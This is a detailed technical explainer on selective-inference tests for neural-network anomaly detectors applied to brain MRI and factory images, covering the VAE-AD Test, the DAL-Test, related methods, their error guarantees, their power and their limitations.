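Suppose that an image consists of a single pixel, and let T be the pixel's departure from its healthy value. T is pure noise with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The detector flags the pixel if |T| is at least 2, which happens in 4.55% of healthy images. If T is 2.2 in one image, the probability of a value at least that far from zero is 0.028, which looks like good evidence of an anomaly. This is the naive p-value, which ignores the fact that the image was tested only because the detector flagged it.

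But the detector flags only images in which |T| is at least 2, so each flagged image has a naive p-value of 0.0455 or less. At a cut-off of 0.05, the naive test therefore confirms every false alarm.

The remedy is to compare the image only with other images that the detector would have flagged. The selective p-value is

P(|T| ≥ 2.2) / P(|T| ≥ 2) = 0.0278 / 0.0455 = 0.61

So 61% of false alarms are at least as extreme as this one, and the evidence has disappeared.

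| T | Naive p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.028 | 0.61 |
| 2.5 | 0.012 | 0.27 |
| 3.0 | 0.0027 | 0.059 |
| 3.5 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| 4.0 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |

A strong anomaly is still significant after the correction, but a moderate one may not be. T must reach 3.05 for a selective p-value of 0.05, compared with 1.96 for a naive one. If a real lesion raises the pixel by 3 on average, the detector flags it 84% of the time, and the selective test's power, the share of such lesions it confirms, is 48%.

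### The null hypothesis for an image

To extend this to an image of n pixels, Miwa and colleagues treat the image as a true signal plus noise:

X = s + ε

The signal s can take any value in any pixel. The noise ε follows a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the noise varies in each pixel and how strongly it is correlated between pixels. The VAE-AD Test estimates Σ from normal images that were not used to train the VAE.

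Let A be the region that the detector flags at the threshold λ. The null hypothesis is that the true signal has the same mean inside A as in the rest of the image. The test statistic is the corresponding difference in the observed image:

T = (mean brightness of the flagged pixels) − (mean brightness of all the other pixels)

T is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weight 1/|A| on each flagged pixel and −1/|Aᶜ| on each of the others, where |A| and |Aᶜ| are the numbers of pixels in the two groups. A weighted sum of normally distributed values is also normal. If somebody had fixed the region before seeing the image, T would therefore follow a normal distribution with mean 0 under the null hypothesis. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of T is

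σ √(1/|A| + 1/|Aᶜ|)

In a 64 × 64 image with 40 flagged pixels and σ = 0.05, T has a standard deviation of 0.008, because averaging over 40 pixels removes most of the noise. A brightness difference of only 0.04 is therefore five standard deviations, which gives a naive p-value of about 0.0000005.

This naive p-value is invalid because the detector selected those 40 pixels for their large errors. Even in an image of pure noise, it would flag the places where the noise was largest.

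### Conditioning on the region

As in the one-pixel case, the correction is to compare the image only with images in which the detector would have flagged the same region. Miwa and colleagues require that, for every possible region A,

P(p ≤ α | the detector flags A) ≤ α

when the null hypothesis holds. If the error rate is at most α for each region separately, it is also at most α over all regions together, since the overall rate is a weighted average of the separate ones.

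The difficulty lies in finding the images that lead to the same region. A 64 × 64 image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the images for which a neural network flags one particular set of pixels form a complicated part of that space. The test avoids searching all of it by holding everything about the image fixed except T. This leaves a single line of images,

x(z) = a + b·z

where z is the value of T in each image, a is the part of the observed image that does not affect T, and b is the direction in which T changes. (In symbols, if η is the list of weights, then b = Ση / ηᵀΣη and a = x − b·T(x).) With independent noise, moving along this line has a simple effect. If z rises by 0.1 in the example, each of the 40 flagged pixels becomes brighter by 0.099 and each of the other 4,056 becomes darker by 0.001. The pattern within each group stays the same.

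Fixing a is valid because a is independent of T under the normal model, so its value gives no information about how large T should be.

The next step is to run the detector along the line and note every z at which it flags exactly the observed region. These values form a set of intervals, which Miwa and colleagues call 𝒵. Without any selection, T would follow the bell curve described above. Given the selection, it follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the same bell curve with everything outside 𝒵 cut away and the rest scaled up to a total probability of 1. The selective p-value is

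p = P(|Z| ≥ |T| and Z lies in 𝒵) / P(Z lies in 𝒵)

where Z is a draw from the untruncated curve.

For example, suppose T is 2.4 standard deviations and the detector flags the same region for z between 1.8 and 2.6 and again between 3.1 and 3.5. The area under the bell curve over these intervals is 0.0320, of which 0.0043 lies at 2.4 or beyond. The selective p-value is 0.0043/0.0320, or 0.13, while the naive p-value is 0.016.

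### How the intervals become computable

𝒵 would be hard to find for an ordinary function of 4,096 variables, but Miwa and colleagues use the fact that most image networks consist of piecewise-linear parts. Each part follows one straight line within certain limits and switches to another beyond them. The convolutions and upsampling steps in a VAE are linear throughout. Its usual activation function, the ReLU, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, which gives two straight lines that meet at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is also piecewise linear. A chain of such parts is also piecewise linear.

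Along the line of images, each unit's input is therefore linear in z until some unit switches. If a unit's input is −1 + 0.5z, the unit outputs 0 up to z = 2 and −1 + 0.5z after that. Setting each unit's input to zero and solving for z gives the stretch over which no unit switches, and on that stretch the reconstruction is linear in z. Subtracting the image, taking the absolute value and averaging neighbouring pixels add only a few more switching points.

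The last step is to find where each pixel's smoothed error crosses the threshold λ. Suppose that between z = 1 and z = 3 a pixel's smoothed error is 0.9 + 0.2z, and that λ is 1.2. The error reaches λ at z = 1.5, so the detector flags that pixel from 1.5 to 3. Repeating this for every pixel gives the exact limits on z within which the flagged region stays the same.

The search along the line proceeds as follows.

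1. Start ten standard deviations below −|T|.
2. Compute the interval around the current z on which the network stays linear and the flagged region does not change.
3. If that region is identical to the observed one, add the interval to 𝒵.
4. Move just past the end of the interval and repeat, until z is ten standard deviations above |T|.

The bell curve has negligible probability beyond these limits, so the computer examines only the pieces of the network that this line crosses within them, even though the total number of pieces grows exponentially with the network's depth and width.

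The test requires the detector to return the same region every time it receives the same image, so the decoder receives the mean of the code instead of a random draw. Some networks contain smooth functions such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, which Miwa and colleagues propose approximating with many short straight segments.

A faster version of the test skips the search and uses only the interval that contains the observed image. It remains valid but loses most of its power, because it compares the image with an extremely narrow set of alternatives. For example, if T is eight standard deviations, which would usually be overwhelming evidence, but the interval runs only from 7.9 to 8.1, the p-value is 0.31. The full search avoids this loss of power when it finds the same region in adjoining intervals, where some unit has switched, or elsewhere on the line.

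Even the full test requires the region to match exactly. If making a lesion slightly fainter would remove one border pixel from the region, 𝒵 ends there, and the lesion is harder to confirm.

### Simulations on pure noise

Miwa and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images with no signal. They trained a VAE with a code of ten numbers on 1,000 images of noise, then generated 1,000 new noise images at each of four sizes, from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 pixels. They did this once with independent noise and once with noise correlated between neighbouring pixels. Every region the detector flagged in these images was a false alarm, so a valid test at α = 0.05 should confirm about 5% of them.

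The experiments compared four methods: the naive test, the full VAE-AD Test, a one-interval version of it that takes less computation, and the Bonferroni correction. The last is a standard adjustment for testing many hypotheses, and it multiplies the p-value by the number of hypotheses. Each of the n pixels can be in or out of the region, so there are 2ⁿ possible regions to correct for. For a 16 × 16 pixel image this number has 78 digits, and a region would have to differ from the rest by about 19 standard deviations to be significant.

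The naive test confirmed far more than 5% of the false alarms at every size, while the other three methods stayed within that limit. To measure power, Miwa and colleagues brightened a randomly placed region in 1,000 images of 16 × 16 pixels by one to four times the standard deviation of the noise. The VAE-AD Test confirmed the most of these regions and Bonferroni the fewest.

*si4onnx* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the same research group that runs the interval calculations automatically on most standard networks. Its worked example is a single 16 × 16 noise image in which a different kind of network picked out a region. The naive p-value was 0.093, the selective p-value 0.43, the one-interval version 0.35 and the Bonferroni value 1.

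The paper also explains why two other common remedies do not work here. Splitting the data, so that the region is chosen on one half and tested on the other, fails because there is only one image. Shuffling the pixels many times to see how often a region appears by chance fails because a few very bright pixels can still trigger the detector after shuffling, so the shuffled images poorly represent an image with no anomaly.

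Miwa and colleagues also simulated noise that was not exactly normal, such as skewed or heavier-tailed noise, and report that the error rate stayed close to its target. The departures from normal were small, though. The largest had a Wasserstein distance of 0.04 standard deviations, which is how far, on average, one would have to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other.

### Ten slices out of 941

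For real images, Miwa and colleagues used the lower-grade glioma slices described earlier. In their leading example, the detector flagged a region on a tumour-free slice. The naive p-value was 0.000 (below 0.0005) but the selective p-value was 0.668, so the test correctly found the region not significant. For a slice with a tumour, both p-values were 0.000.

Miwa and colleagues print p-values for ten examples of each kind:

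| | Tumour-free examples | Tumour examples |
|---|---|---|
| Naive p-value | 0.000 in eight, 0.011 and 0.012 in the others | 0.000 in all ten |
| Selective p-value | from 0.137 to 0.849 | from 0.000 to 0.048 |
| Confirmed by the selective test at 0.05 | none | all ten |

The paper concludes that selective p-values distinguish true detections from false ones. The individual examples agree with that, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives the share of all 941 tumour-free slices on which the test rejected the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis held on all of them and the detector flagged something on each, about 47 would have a p-value of 0.05 or less by chance. None of the ten tumour-free examples does, but even if they were a random sample, they would be compatible with a rejection rate as high as 26%. The test's power on the 939 tumour slices is also unknown, and one of the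 tumours shown was only narrowly significant, with a p-value of 0.048.

### Noise is only one cause of false alarms

Miwa and colleagues write that a cut-off of 0.05 can keep "the false detection probability below 5% rigorously". This is true if a false detection means a region that the detector flagged because of random noise. For a radiologist, it means a flagged region without disease, and a detector can flag regions in a healthy brain for reasons other than random noise.

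The null hypothesis is that the flagged region and the rest of the image have the same mean signal. This was exactly true in the simulations, where the signal was zero everywhere, but a healthy brain is not uniform. On a T2 slice, the ventricles (the brain's fluid-filled cavities) might have a brightness of 0.9, while the rest of the slice averages 0.5. Suppose the VAE reconstructs a ventricle slightly too narrow and the detector flags 40 pixels of fluid along its wall. The difference of 0.4 is real, and it is 50 times the standard deviation of 0.008 from the earlier example. The null hypothesis is therefore false even though the slice contains no tumour. Rejecting it is correct, so the 5% limit on type I errors does not apply, but the result is still a false alarm.

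If the same person were scanned again, the noise would be different, but the ventricle would be in the same place and the VAE would draw it too narrow again. A small selective p-value is evidence that the brightness difference would still be there on the second scan and isn't just noise. It doesn't rule out normal anatomy. Most of the false alarms described earlier came from folds, borders and enlarged ventricles that the models failed to reproduce, and all of these would be there on a second scan too.

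The null hypothesis can be false even for perfectly average tissue. As Miwa and colleagues define the statistic, the comparison group is every unflagged pixel in the image, including the black area around the head. If that area has a brightness of 0 and fills half of the image, and the brain averages 0.5, the comparison group averages about 0.25. Any flagged patch of ordinary tissue would then be about twice as bright as the "rest". (The *si4onnx* software lets the user exclude such an area with a mask.)

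If normal anatomy makes the null hypothesis false, tumour-free slices should also have small p-values, but the ten examples have large ones. There are several possible reasons.

- The estimate of the noise may include differences between people. If the covariance matrix Σ comes from comparing many healthy brains, it contains their varying anatomy as well as scanner noise, and it is much larger than scanner noise alone. Two of the tumour-free examples point this way. Their naive p-values of 0.011 and 0.012 correspond to a difference of only about 2.5 standard deviations, which is surprisingly small for a region of brain tissue if scanner noise were the only variation.
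- The flagged region may contain both bright and dark tissue. The detector ignores the sign of the error, so 20 pixels of fluid at 0.9 and 60 of white matter at 0.37 can end up in one region with an average of 0.50, the same as the rest of the slice. A tumour with a bright rim and a dark core could escape confirmation in the same way.
- The requirement that the region match exactly can leave such short intervals that the test has little power.

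Whichever reason applies, a large p-value in these slices does not show that the null hypothesis is true. The test may still separate healthy slices from diseased ones in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Checking this would require measurements on many healthy people, as for any other detector.

If Σ includes anatomy, the assumption of a normal distribution also becomes doubtful. The pixel from the earlier example, at the edge of a fold, shows fluid in half of healthy people and cortex in the other half, so its brightness takes one of two values instead of following a normal distribution. The Wasserstein distance between this distribution and the normal one is 0.54 standard deviations, about 13 times the largest departure in the robustness test.

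### When the noise estimate is wrong

The limit on type I errors also depends on the estimated size of the noise. In the one-pixel example, suppose the true standard deviation is 1 but the operator estimates it as 0.8. The detector's threshold of 2 is then treated as 2.5 standard deviations, and the test confirms any flagged pixel beyond 2.74. Pure noise passes 2.74 in 0.62% of images, while the detector flags 4.55%, so the test confirms about 14% of false alarms instead of 5%.

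A scanner that produces noisier images than those used to estimate Σ would cause this error. A hospital would need new data after changing its equipment, as with conformal calibration, but probably fewer scans, because estimating the noise takes less data than estimating the extreme tail of a ranking.

The conditioning also corrects only for choices the detector makes. If a radiologist looks at the map, lowers λ until a suspicious area appears and then runs the test, the p-value is not corrected for the choice of λ.

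### One p-value for everything flagged in a slice

The region A is the set of all flagged pixels in the slice, whether or not they touch. Suppose the detector flags 300 pixels. Of these, 250 belong to a tumour that is 0.2 brighter than the unflagged pixels, and 50 lie along healthy folds on the other side of the brain that are no brighter. The flagged pixels are 0.17 brighter on average, and the p-value could be tiny. It applies to all 300 pixels together, so the radiologist can't use it to distinguish the tumour from the folds.

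The test also limits errors per slice rather than per person. If the detector flags something on all 139 slices of a scan and the null hypothesis holds on each, the test would confirm about seven slices by chance at α = 0.05. Keeping the rate per person at 5% would require a cut-off of about 0.0004 per slice, which would reduce the test's power.

### A count in healthy people

The best evidence on how often this kind of test rejects in real healthy people comes from *Statistical testing on generative AI anomaly detection tools in Alzheimer's Disease diagnosis* (He, 2024). The study used the same null hypothesis and method on a different kind of image, a map of how the brain had changed between two MRI scans taken at least a year apart, cut down to one slice of 80 × 80 pixels. The VAE also received the person's age and the time between the scans. The study trained it on 600 healthy people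 and estimated the noise from another 88. The detector flagged pixels only in the ventricles, which widen as the surrounding brain shrinks.

The table shows how many people the test confirmed as abnormal. The patients had Alzheimer's disease or late mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes it.

| Test | Healthy people (of 100) | Patients (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, α = 0.05 | 74 | 93 |
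| Bonferroni, α = 0.05 | 0 | 7 |
| Selective, α = 0.01 | 2 | 12 |
| Selective, α = 0.05 | 6 | 36 |
| Selective, α = 0.10 | 10 | 51 |

The selective test confirmed a flagged region in close to the expected number of healthy people at all three levels, although with 100 people the true rate behind the 6% figure could be between about 2% and 13%. The naive test did so for almost three-quarters of them. However, the selective test lost power, missing two-thirds of the patients at α = 0.05.

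This result does not settle the objection about anatomy, because a map of change removes much of the anatomy before the test begins. A ventricle that stays the same size hardly appears in the map, however bright it is on the original scans. The signal in a healthy person is therefore close to uniform, and the null hypothesis is close to true. With a single scan for a tumour, there is no earlier image to subtract, so the anatomy remains. The result does suggest that selective tests can work on real brains if healthy brains give a nearly uniform input.

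### Other comparisons

Miwa and colleagues present the difference in means as only an example. Their method covers any null hypothesis of the form

ηᵀs = c

where η is any list of weights that depends on the flagged region and c is a constant. They mention the maximum difference, and differences after applying an image filter, as other quantities that fit. This is a real answer to part of the objection, because the user can choose a comparison that suits brain anatomy better.

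One of the alternatives that *si4onnx* offers compares the flagged region with a band of pixels around it instead of with the whole image. This removes the problem of the black background, and a patch of white matter surrounded by white matter would no longer differ from its comparison group. But a ventricle is also brighter than the tissue next to it, so the null hypothesis would still be false there.

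Setting c to the usual brightness difference between a ventricle and its surroundings would not be enough either. The null hypothesis would be that this person's difference equals c exactly, but healthy people vary around the average. The more pixels the region contains, the smaller the noise in its mean, and the more easily the test will reject the null hypothesis over a clinically unimportant difference. A useful null hypothesis would allow a normal range instead of a single value.

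*Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference*, by Niihori, Nishino and colleagues, instead compares an image with a similar one from a store of normal examples. The null hypothesis is that the two have the same true signal, and the aim is to determine whether an anomaly comes from the signal or is "merely a consequence of the noise". For a normal image of a factory-made capsule, a patch had a naive p-value of 0.045 and a selective one of 0.394. The true signal differs between healthy people's brains, whereas it may well be nearly the same in two good capsules from one production line. Given precise enough images, the same test on brain scans could therefore reject the null hypothesis for every pair of healthy people.

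Miwa and colleagues list three limitations. The method applies only to certain types of network, and extending it to others would need new work. The computation needed for the p-value grows with the size of the VAE. They also used simple definitions of the region and the test statistic, and write that it is unknown whether the framework can be applied to more complex ones. This last limitation qualifies their claim of generality, because the formula covers any fixed weighted sum of pixels, but a statistic that allowed for the normal range of ventricle sizes at a given age would not have that form.

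*Statistical Test for Diffusion-Based Anomaly Localization via Selective Inference* (Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to diffusion models. It compares the flagged region with the same region in a reference image, rather than with the rest of the slice.

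## The DAL-Test: the same guarantee for diffusion models, and the tumours it misses

Katsuoka and colleagues first released their test for diffusion models, the DAL-Test (Diffusion-based Anomaly Localization), in 2024 and revised it in April 2026. Like the VAE-AD Test, it conditions on the flagged region, but it uses a different detector and comparison. On brain scans it confirmed 5% of the regions flagged in tumour-free slices, as intended, but its power on slices with a tumour was only 28%.

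### Fixing the noise

A diffusion model normally draws fresh noise on each run, so it can flag different regions in the same image, which selective inference doesn't allow. Katsuoka and colleagues therefore draw the noise once and treat it as a constant. The noisy image is then a linear function of the scan, and because their denoising network is piecewise linear, the search along the line of images works as before. To keep the search practical, they remove the noise in five large steps instead of hundreds of small ones.

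Fixing the noise doesn't harm the guarantee, because the noise is independent of the patient's scan. But with another draw of the noise, the detector would flag a slightly different region and the p-value would change. An operator who tried five draws and reported the smallest p-value could confirm up to 25% of false alarms at a nominal 5% significance level.

The anomaly maps also differ slightly, because the VAE-AD Test takes the absolute error of each pixel and then averages over neighbours, whereas the DAL-Test averages the signed errors first. If a model blurs a sharp edge so that one row of pixels is 0.3 too bright and the next is 0.3 too dark, the absolute errors average 0.3, but the signed errors largely cancel. Averaging signed errors should reduce alarms along folds, though it could also hide a thin lesion with a bright rim and a dark core.

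### Another person's slice as the comparison

The reference image in the DAL-Test is a randomly chosen normal slice from somebody else. If A is the flagged region, the test statistic is

T = (mean of the patient's pixels in A) − (mean of the reference's pixels in A)

and the null hypothesis is that the two true means are equal. With independent noise of standard deviation σ in both images, the standard deviation of T is σ√(2/|A|). For the earlier example of 40 pixels and σ = 0.05, this is 0.011, compared with 0.008 for the VAE-AD Test, because the reference contributes noise of its own.

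The line of images now changes both slices. If T rises by 0.1, each flagged pixel becomes 0.05 brighter in the patient's slice and 0.05 darker in the reference, and all other pixels stay the same. Only the patient's slice goes through the detector, so the reference affects T but not the flagged region.

This comparison removes two problems of the earlier test. First, the black background no longer enters the average, and Katsuoka and colleagues also exclude everything outside the brain from the flagged region. Second, the test now compares a ventricle with the same place in another head, which is usually also a ventricle, rather than with the brain tissue around it.

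### Results on brain slices

For the brain experiment, Katsuoka and colleagues took one horizontal slice (number 95 of 155) from each of 934 T2-FLAIR scans in the 2023 BraTS challenge and shrank it from 240 × 240 to 64 × 64 pixels. Each pixel then covers a square 3.75 mm across, so a tumour 1 cm wide fills about six pixels. Of the slices, 402 contained marked tumour and 532 did not.

The 532 "normal" images come from a tumour challenge, so the people scanned have a tumour at some other level of the brain. The dataset description that Katsuoka and colleagues cite covers meningiomas, which grow from the membranes around the brain. A meningioma can press on tissue several slices away, and on FLAIR it often looks much like grey matter, so the error rate and the power may both be different for gliomas.

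They also ran the test on 50 normal and 50 defective images of each product from MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured goods. The table gives the share of normal images in which each test confirmed a flagged region at α = 0.05, and the power of the selective test.

| Images | Naive test, normal images | Selective test, normal images | Selective test, power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain slices | 59% | 5% | 28% |
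| Bottles | 46% | 4% | 18% |
| Cables | 88% | 2% | 40% |
| Metal grids | 82% | 6% | 34% |
| Transistors | 86% | 8% | 28% |

The Bonferroni correction confirmed nothing, in normal or abnormal images of any kind.

The 5% for brain slices is imprecise. The researchers trained the model on 312 of the normal slices, which left 220 for testing, reference images and noise estimation. Even if they had tested on all 220, a measured 5% would be compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 9%. However, the slices come from different scans, so they are closer to independent than neighbouring slices of one brain.

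The way Katsuoka and colleagues prepared the scans probably inflates the test's measured power. They standardised each scan's brightness using its mean and variance outside the tumour, which experts had outlined. A new patient's scan has no such outline. Suppose healthy tissue has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a tumour filling a tenth of the brain averages 2. If the tumour pixels vary as much as the healthy ones, including them in the calculation lowers the tumour's average standardised brightness from 2.0 to about 1.5, which also reduces its difference from the reference.

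### Why Bonferroni confirms nothing

As before, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the naive p-value by the number of possible regions, 2ⁿ for n pixels. For a slice of 4,096 pixels, that number has 1,234 digits. For its corrected p-value to stay below 0.05, a region would have to differ from the reference by about 75 standard deviations. For the 40-pixel region in the example, that is a brightness difference of 0.84 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

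The multiplier is far larger than necessary because the Bonferroni correction counts two regions that differ by one pixel as separate tests, even though their results are almost the same. It also counts regions that the detector could never produce. A researcher who listed 100 anatomical regions in advance would need only about 3.5 standard deviations for significance, but the test would then apply to those regions and not to the outline that the detector drew.

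The Alzheimer's study by He, where Bonferroni confirmed seven of 110 patients, is an odd exception. Its images had 6,400 pixels, so the full multiplier would have required about 94 standard deviations. He may have used a smaller multiplier.

### Why the permutation test confirms too much

Katsuoka and colleagues also tried a permutation test in their simulations. They shuffled the pixels of each image 1,000 times, ran the detector on every shuffled copy, and used the share of copies with a larger test statistic as the p-value. The test's false alarm rate exceeded the 5% limit on images of pure noise.

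They don't explain the failure, but correlated noise offers a simple reason. In one of their two settings, neighbouring pixels in a row have a correlation of 0.5. If each pixel's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average of a 3 × 3 block has a standard deviation of 0.45. Shuffling breaks the correlation and reduces this to 0.33. The detector uses such averages, so an image of pure noise contains stronger blobs than its shuffled copies and looks unusual beside them. The mismatch would be worse for a brain slice, because shuffling also destroys the anatomy.

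Shuffling independent noise doesn't change its distribution, so any excess there needs another explanation. One explanation may be that the detector flags nothing in some shuffled copies. Counting those copies as unremarkable would make any image with an alarm look rare.

### What conditioning costs

For every tumour slice that the DAL-Test confirmed, it left two or three unconfirmed. Some of that loss may come from the detector. For brain slices, Katsuoka and colleagues added noise only up to step 300 of 1,000. On the common noise schedule described earlier, the image still has a weight of 0.63 at that step, against 0.78 for the noise. A tumour 3.6 cm across covers 71 of the shrunken pixels. If it is one standard deviation brighter than healthy tissue, those pixels taken together still stand out from the noise by about seven standard deviations, so the model may rebuild part of the tumour.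 The paper gives no power for the naive test, on the grounds that the naive test is invalid, so its results don't show which unconfirmed tumours the detector missed and which it flagged but the DAL-Test failed to confirm.

The rest of the loss comes from conditioning. Let T be the observed statistic in standard deviations, and let d be how far it can fall, also in standard deviations, before the flagged region changes. For a strong lesion the selective p-value is roughly

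p ≈ e^(−T·d)

provided that the region does not change as T rises and does not reappear at some lower value. To reach 0.05, T·d must be about 3. So a lesion at 10 standard deviations needs a region that stays identical, to the pixel, while T falls by 0.3.

Suppose the detector flags 100 pixels that are on average 0.28 brighter than the reference, and the noise in each pixel is 0.2. Then T is 10 standard deviations and the naive p-value is about 10⁻²³. If T falls by 0.3 standard deviations, the flagged pixels in the patient's slice become only 0.004 darker. If that drops a single border pixel below the threshold λ, the lesion probably goes unconfirmed. A square region of 100 pixels has 36 border pixels. If their scores are spread evenly from λ to λ + 0.3, the lowest is on average only 0.008 above λ, so a margin under 0.004 would not be unusual.

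Some conditions exist only to make the calculation possible. *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025), which describes an early version of the nearest-neighbour test, lists several and notes that they leave the error rate under control but tend to reduce power. In the DAL-Test simulations, the one-interval version also kept its error rate at 5% on pure noise but had less power than the full search. A diffusion model makes the problem worse because the image passes through the network five times, and each pass adds points at which some unit switches.

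But conditioning doesn't always raise a p-value. In photographs of metal nuts, Niihori and colleagues found a small defect with a naive p-value of 0.0029 and a selective p-value below 0.00005. This can happen when the detector would have given a different result at larger values of T, because conditioning excludes those values from the comparison.

### Two healthy people also differ

The reference image prevents fluid from being compared with brain tissue only if the fluid lies in the same place in both heads. Suppose that on FLAIR, fluid has a brightness of 0.1 and tissue 0.5. The detector flags 40 pixels of fluid along the ventricle wall of a 75-year-old patient with wide ventricles. The reference comes from a 40-year-old with narrower ventricles, who has tissue at those pixels. The difference is −0.4, or about 36 standard deviations of noise, so the test will confirm the region as an anomaly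 although both people are healthy.

Folds cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If 40 pixels at the edges of folds each show fluid in half of healthy people and cortex in the other half, the true means of two healthy people will typically differ by about 0.045, four times the noise in T. This holds even if the pixels vary independently, so that many of the differences cancel.

The theorem limits confirmations to 5% among pairs of slices whose flagged regions have exactly the same true mean, a condition that hardly any two healthy people meet. So if the noise estimate Σ covers only scanner noise, the theorem doesn't limit false alarms in healthy people.

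The measured rate was still 5%, and the most likely reason is again that Σ includes differences between people as well as scanner noise. The naive test's 59% is consistent with this, since almost every flagged region would probably have been significant if Σ had included only scanner noise.

This reading makes the guarantee more useful. The true signal becomes the average normal brain and each person's anatomy becomes part of the noise, so the null hypothesis can hold for two healthy people. But the guarantee then requires anatomy to follow a normal distribution, which it does not do at the folds, and it requires a good estimate of the variation. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 pixels has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and at most 220 slices were available to estimate it, so the researchers must have simplified it in a way the paper does not describe.

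Treating anatomy as noise also reduces power, and using a single reference reduces it more than necessary. A lesion that stands out by three standard deviations of the variation between people stands out by only 2.1 when compared with one other person, because that person varies as much as the patient does. A conventional two-sided test at 0.05, before any correction for selection, would then detect the lesion 56% of the time. Using the average of five references would raise this to 78%, and the average of 20 would raise it to 83%. For the factory photographs, Katsuoka and colleagues did use the average of the training images.

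The 5% is also an average over reference images. If a hospital used the same reference slice for all its patients, the peculiarities of the person in that slice would affect every test. Choosing references from people of the same age and sex as the patient should help, as long as the choice doesn't depend on the patient's scan. Picking a new reference after seeing a disappointing p-value would reintroduce selection bias.

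### Tests for other detectors

Researchers have since built selective tests for other kinds of detector. Niihori and colleagues completed one for nearest-neighbour detectors in 2025. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (Tran, Nguyen and Vo, 2025) covered autoencoders that borrow data from another source. A hospital with few records, for instance, can use those of a larger one after a network has mapped both sets into a common form. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Cao, Dang and Vo, 2026), published in September, introduced the most recent test, PADI. It covers Deep SVDD, a network that maps normal examples close to a fixed central point and flags anything that lands too far from it.

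| Detector | Null hypothesis | Data | Normal cases confirmed at α = 0.05 | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (Niihori and colleagues) | The item and a typical close normal example have the same signal | Ten sets of records, ten kinds of factory photograph | No more than about 5%, shown in plots | Highest of the valid methods, shown in plots |
| Autoencoder after domain adaptation (Tran and colleagues) | A flagged record matches the average of the unflagged ones | Heart-disease records | 5.0% and 5.2% (naive: 45% and 70%) | Not given for this example |
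| Deep SVDD (Cao and colleagues) | The item has the same signal as a set of normal references | Five sets of records, five kinds of factory photograph | Close to 5%, shown in plots | Above the one-interval version, shown in plots |
| VAE on maps of change (He) | The flagged region and the rest of the map have the same mean | MRI | 6% of 100 healthy people | 33% of 110 patients |

Only He's study used medical images. The others include some medical data, such as the breast cancer and Parkinson's disease records in the PADI experiments, but these are rows of measurements (30, for example) and don't show anatomy such as folds or ventricles.

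The factory photographs are also easier than brains, most importantly because normal items differ less from one another than healthy brains do. Niihori and colleagues cut each photograph into patches of 30 × 30 pixels and compared each patch with 100 patches from the same position on other normal items. Cao and colleagues go further and assume that all normal references share a single true signal. This may be nearly right for tiles from one production line, but it is wrong for healthy brains, however precise the scanner. According to the early nearest-neighbour paper, its own assumption of normally distributed noise suits factory inspection but is also restrictive in the life sciences.

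The PADI experiments support two of the earlier points about power. Cao and colleagues varied the number of references from five to 20 and found almost no change in power, as one would expect if the first few references provide most of the gain. PADI also conditions on less than the DAL-Test, requiring only that the detector would still have flagged the item, not that it would have drawn the same outline. But because its test statistic adds up absolute differences, PADI has to fix, for every pixel, whether the item is brighter or darker than the average reference. When Cao and colleagues dropped that condition, the test confirmed too many normal cases as anomalies.

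He attributes the low power in the Alzheimer's study mainly to the input. The maps of change capture changes over short intervals well but over long ones poorly, and some patients had scans that were years apart. Using one slice of a three-dimensional scan also discarded most of the information. A better threshold might have helped too.

Testing whole scans would take more computing time, and even small patches are slow. On a graphics processor, Cao and colleagues needed about ten seconds to compute one p-value for a patch of 30 × 30 pixels with a network of four convolutional blocks, and 46 seconds with seven blocks. The search along the line took almost all of that time. They warn against using PADI where errors have serious consequences without first checking its assumptions and validating it in that field, and they write that its p-value is not "a universal probability of anomaly".

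## A screening programme worked through: how many alarms would be true

A person who has just had an alarm wants to know the chance that it is true, which a p-value does not give. Across a group of people that chance is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true. If a share π of the people scanned have a tumour, and the detector raises an alarm for a share s of them and a share f of everybody else, then

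positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Here s is the detector's power and f is its false-positive rate per person. The prevalence π depends on who comes for a scan, not on the detector, and a screening programme scans people without symptoms.

### Tumours nobody suspected

Research studies that scan thousands of volunteers sometimes reveal abnormalities nobody was looking for, called incidental findings. *Incidental findings on brain MRI in the general population* (Vernooij, Ikram and colleagues, 2007) covers 2,000 people in the Rotterdam Study, with a mean age of 63. Benign tumours, mostly meningiomas, turned up in 1.6% of them. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, one further person had a possible glioma and another had several metastases (tumours that have spread from elsewhere in the body). *Prevalence, clinical management, and natural course of incidental findings* (Bos,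 Poels and colleagues, 2016) covers 5,800 people scanned by the Rotterdam group, of whom 143, or 2.5%, had meningiomas.

Pooled estimates are lower, largely because they include younger people. *Incidental findings on brain magnetic resonance imaging* (Morris, Whiteley and colleagues, 2009) combined 16 studies in which 135 of 19,559 people had a tumour, and estimated the prevalence at 0.70% (95% confidence interval 0.47% to 0.98%). One of the 16 studies covered 2,536 German men with a mean age of 21. A later meta-analysis, *Prevalence of incidental intracranial findings on magnetic resonance imaging* (Sunny, Amoo and colleagues, 2022), estimated 1.19% for all tumours and 0.53% for meningiomas alone. Its fitted rate for all tumours rises from 0.5% at age 20 to 1.5% at 60 and 3.4% at 80, although the last figure could be anywhere from 1.2% to 6.6%.

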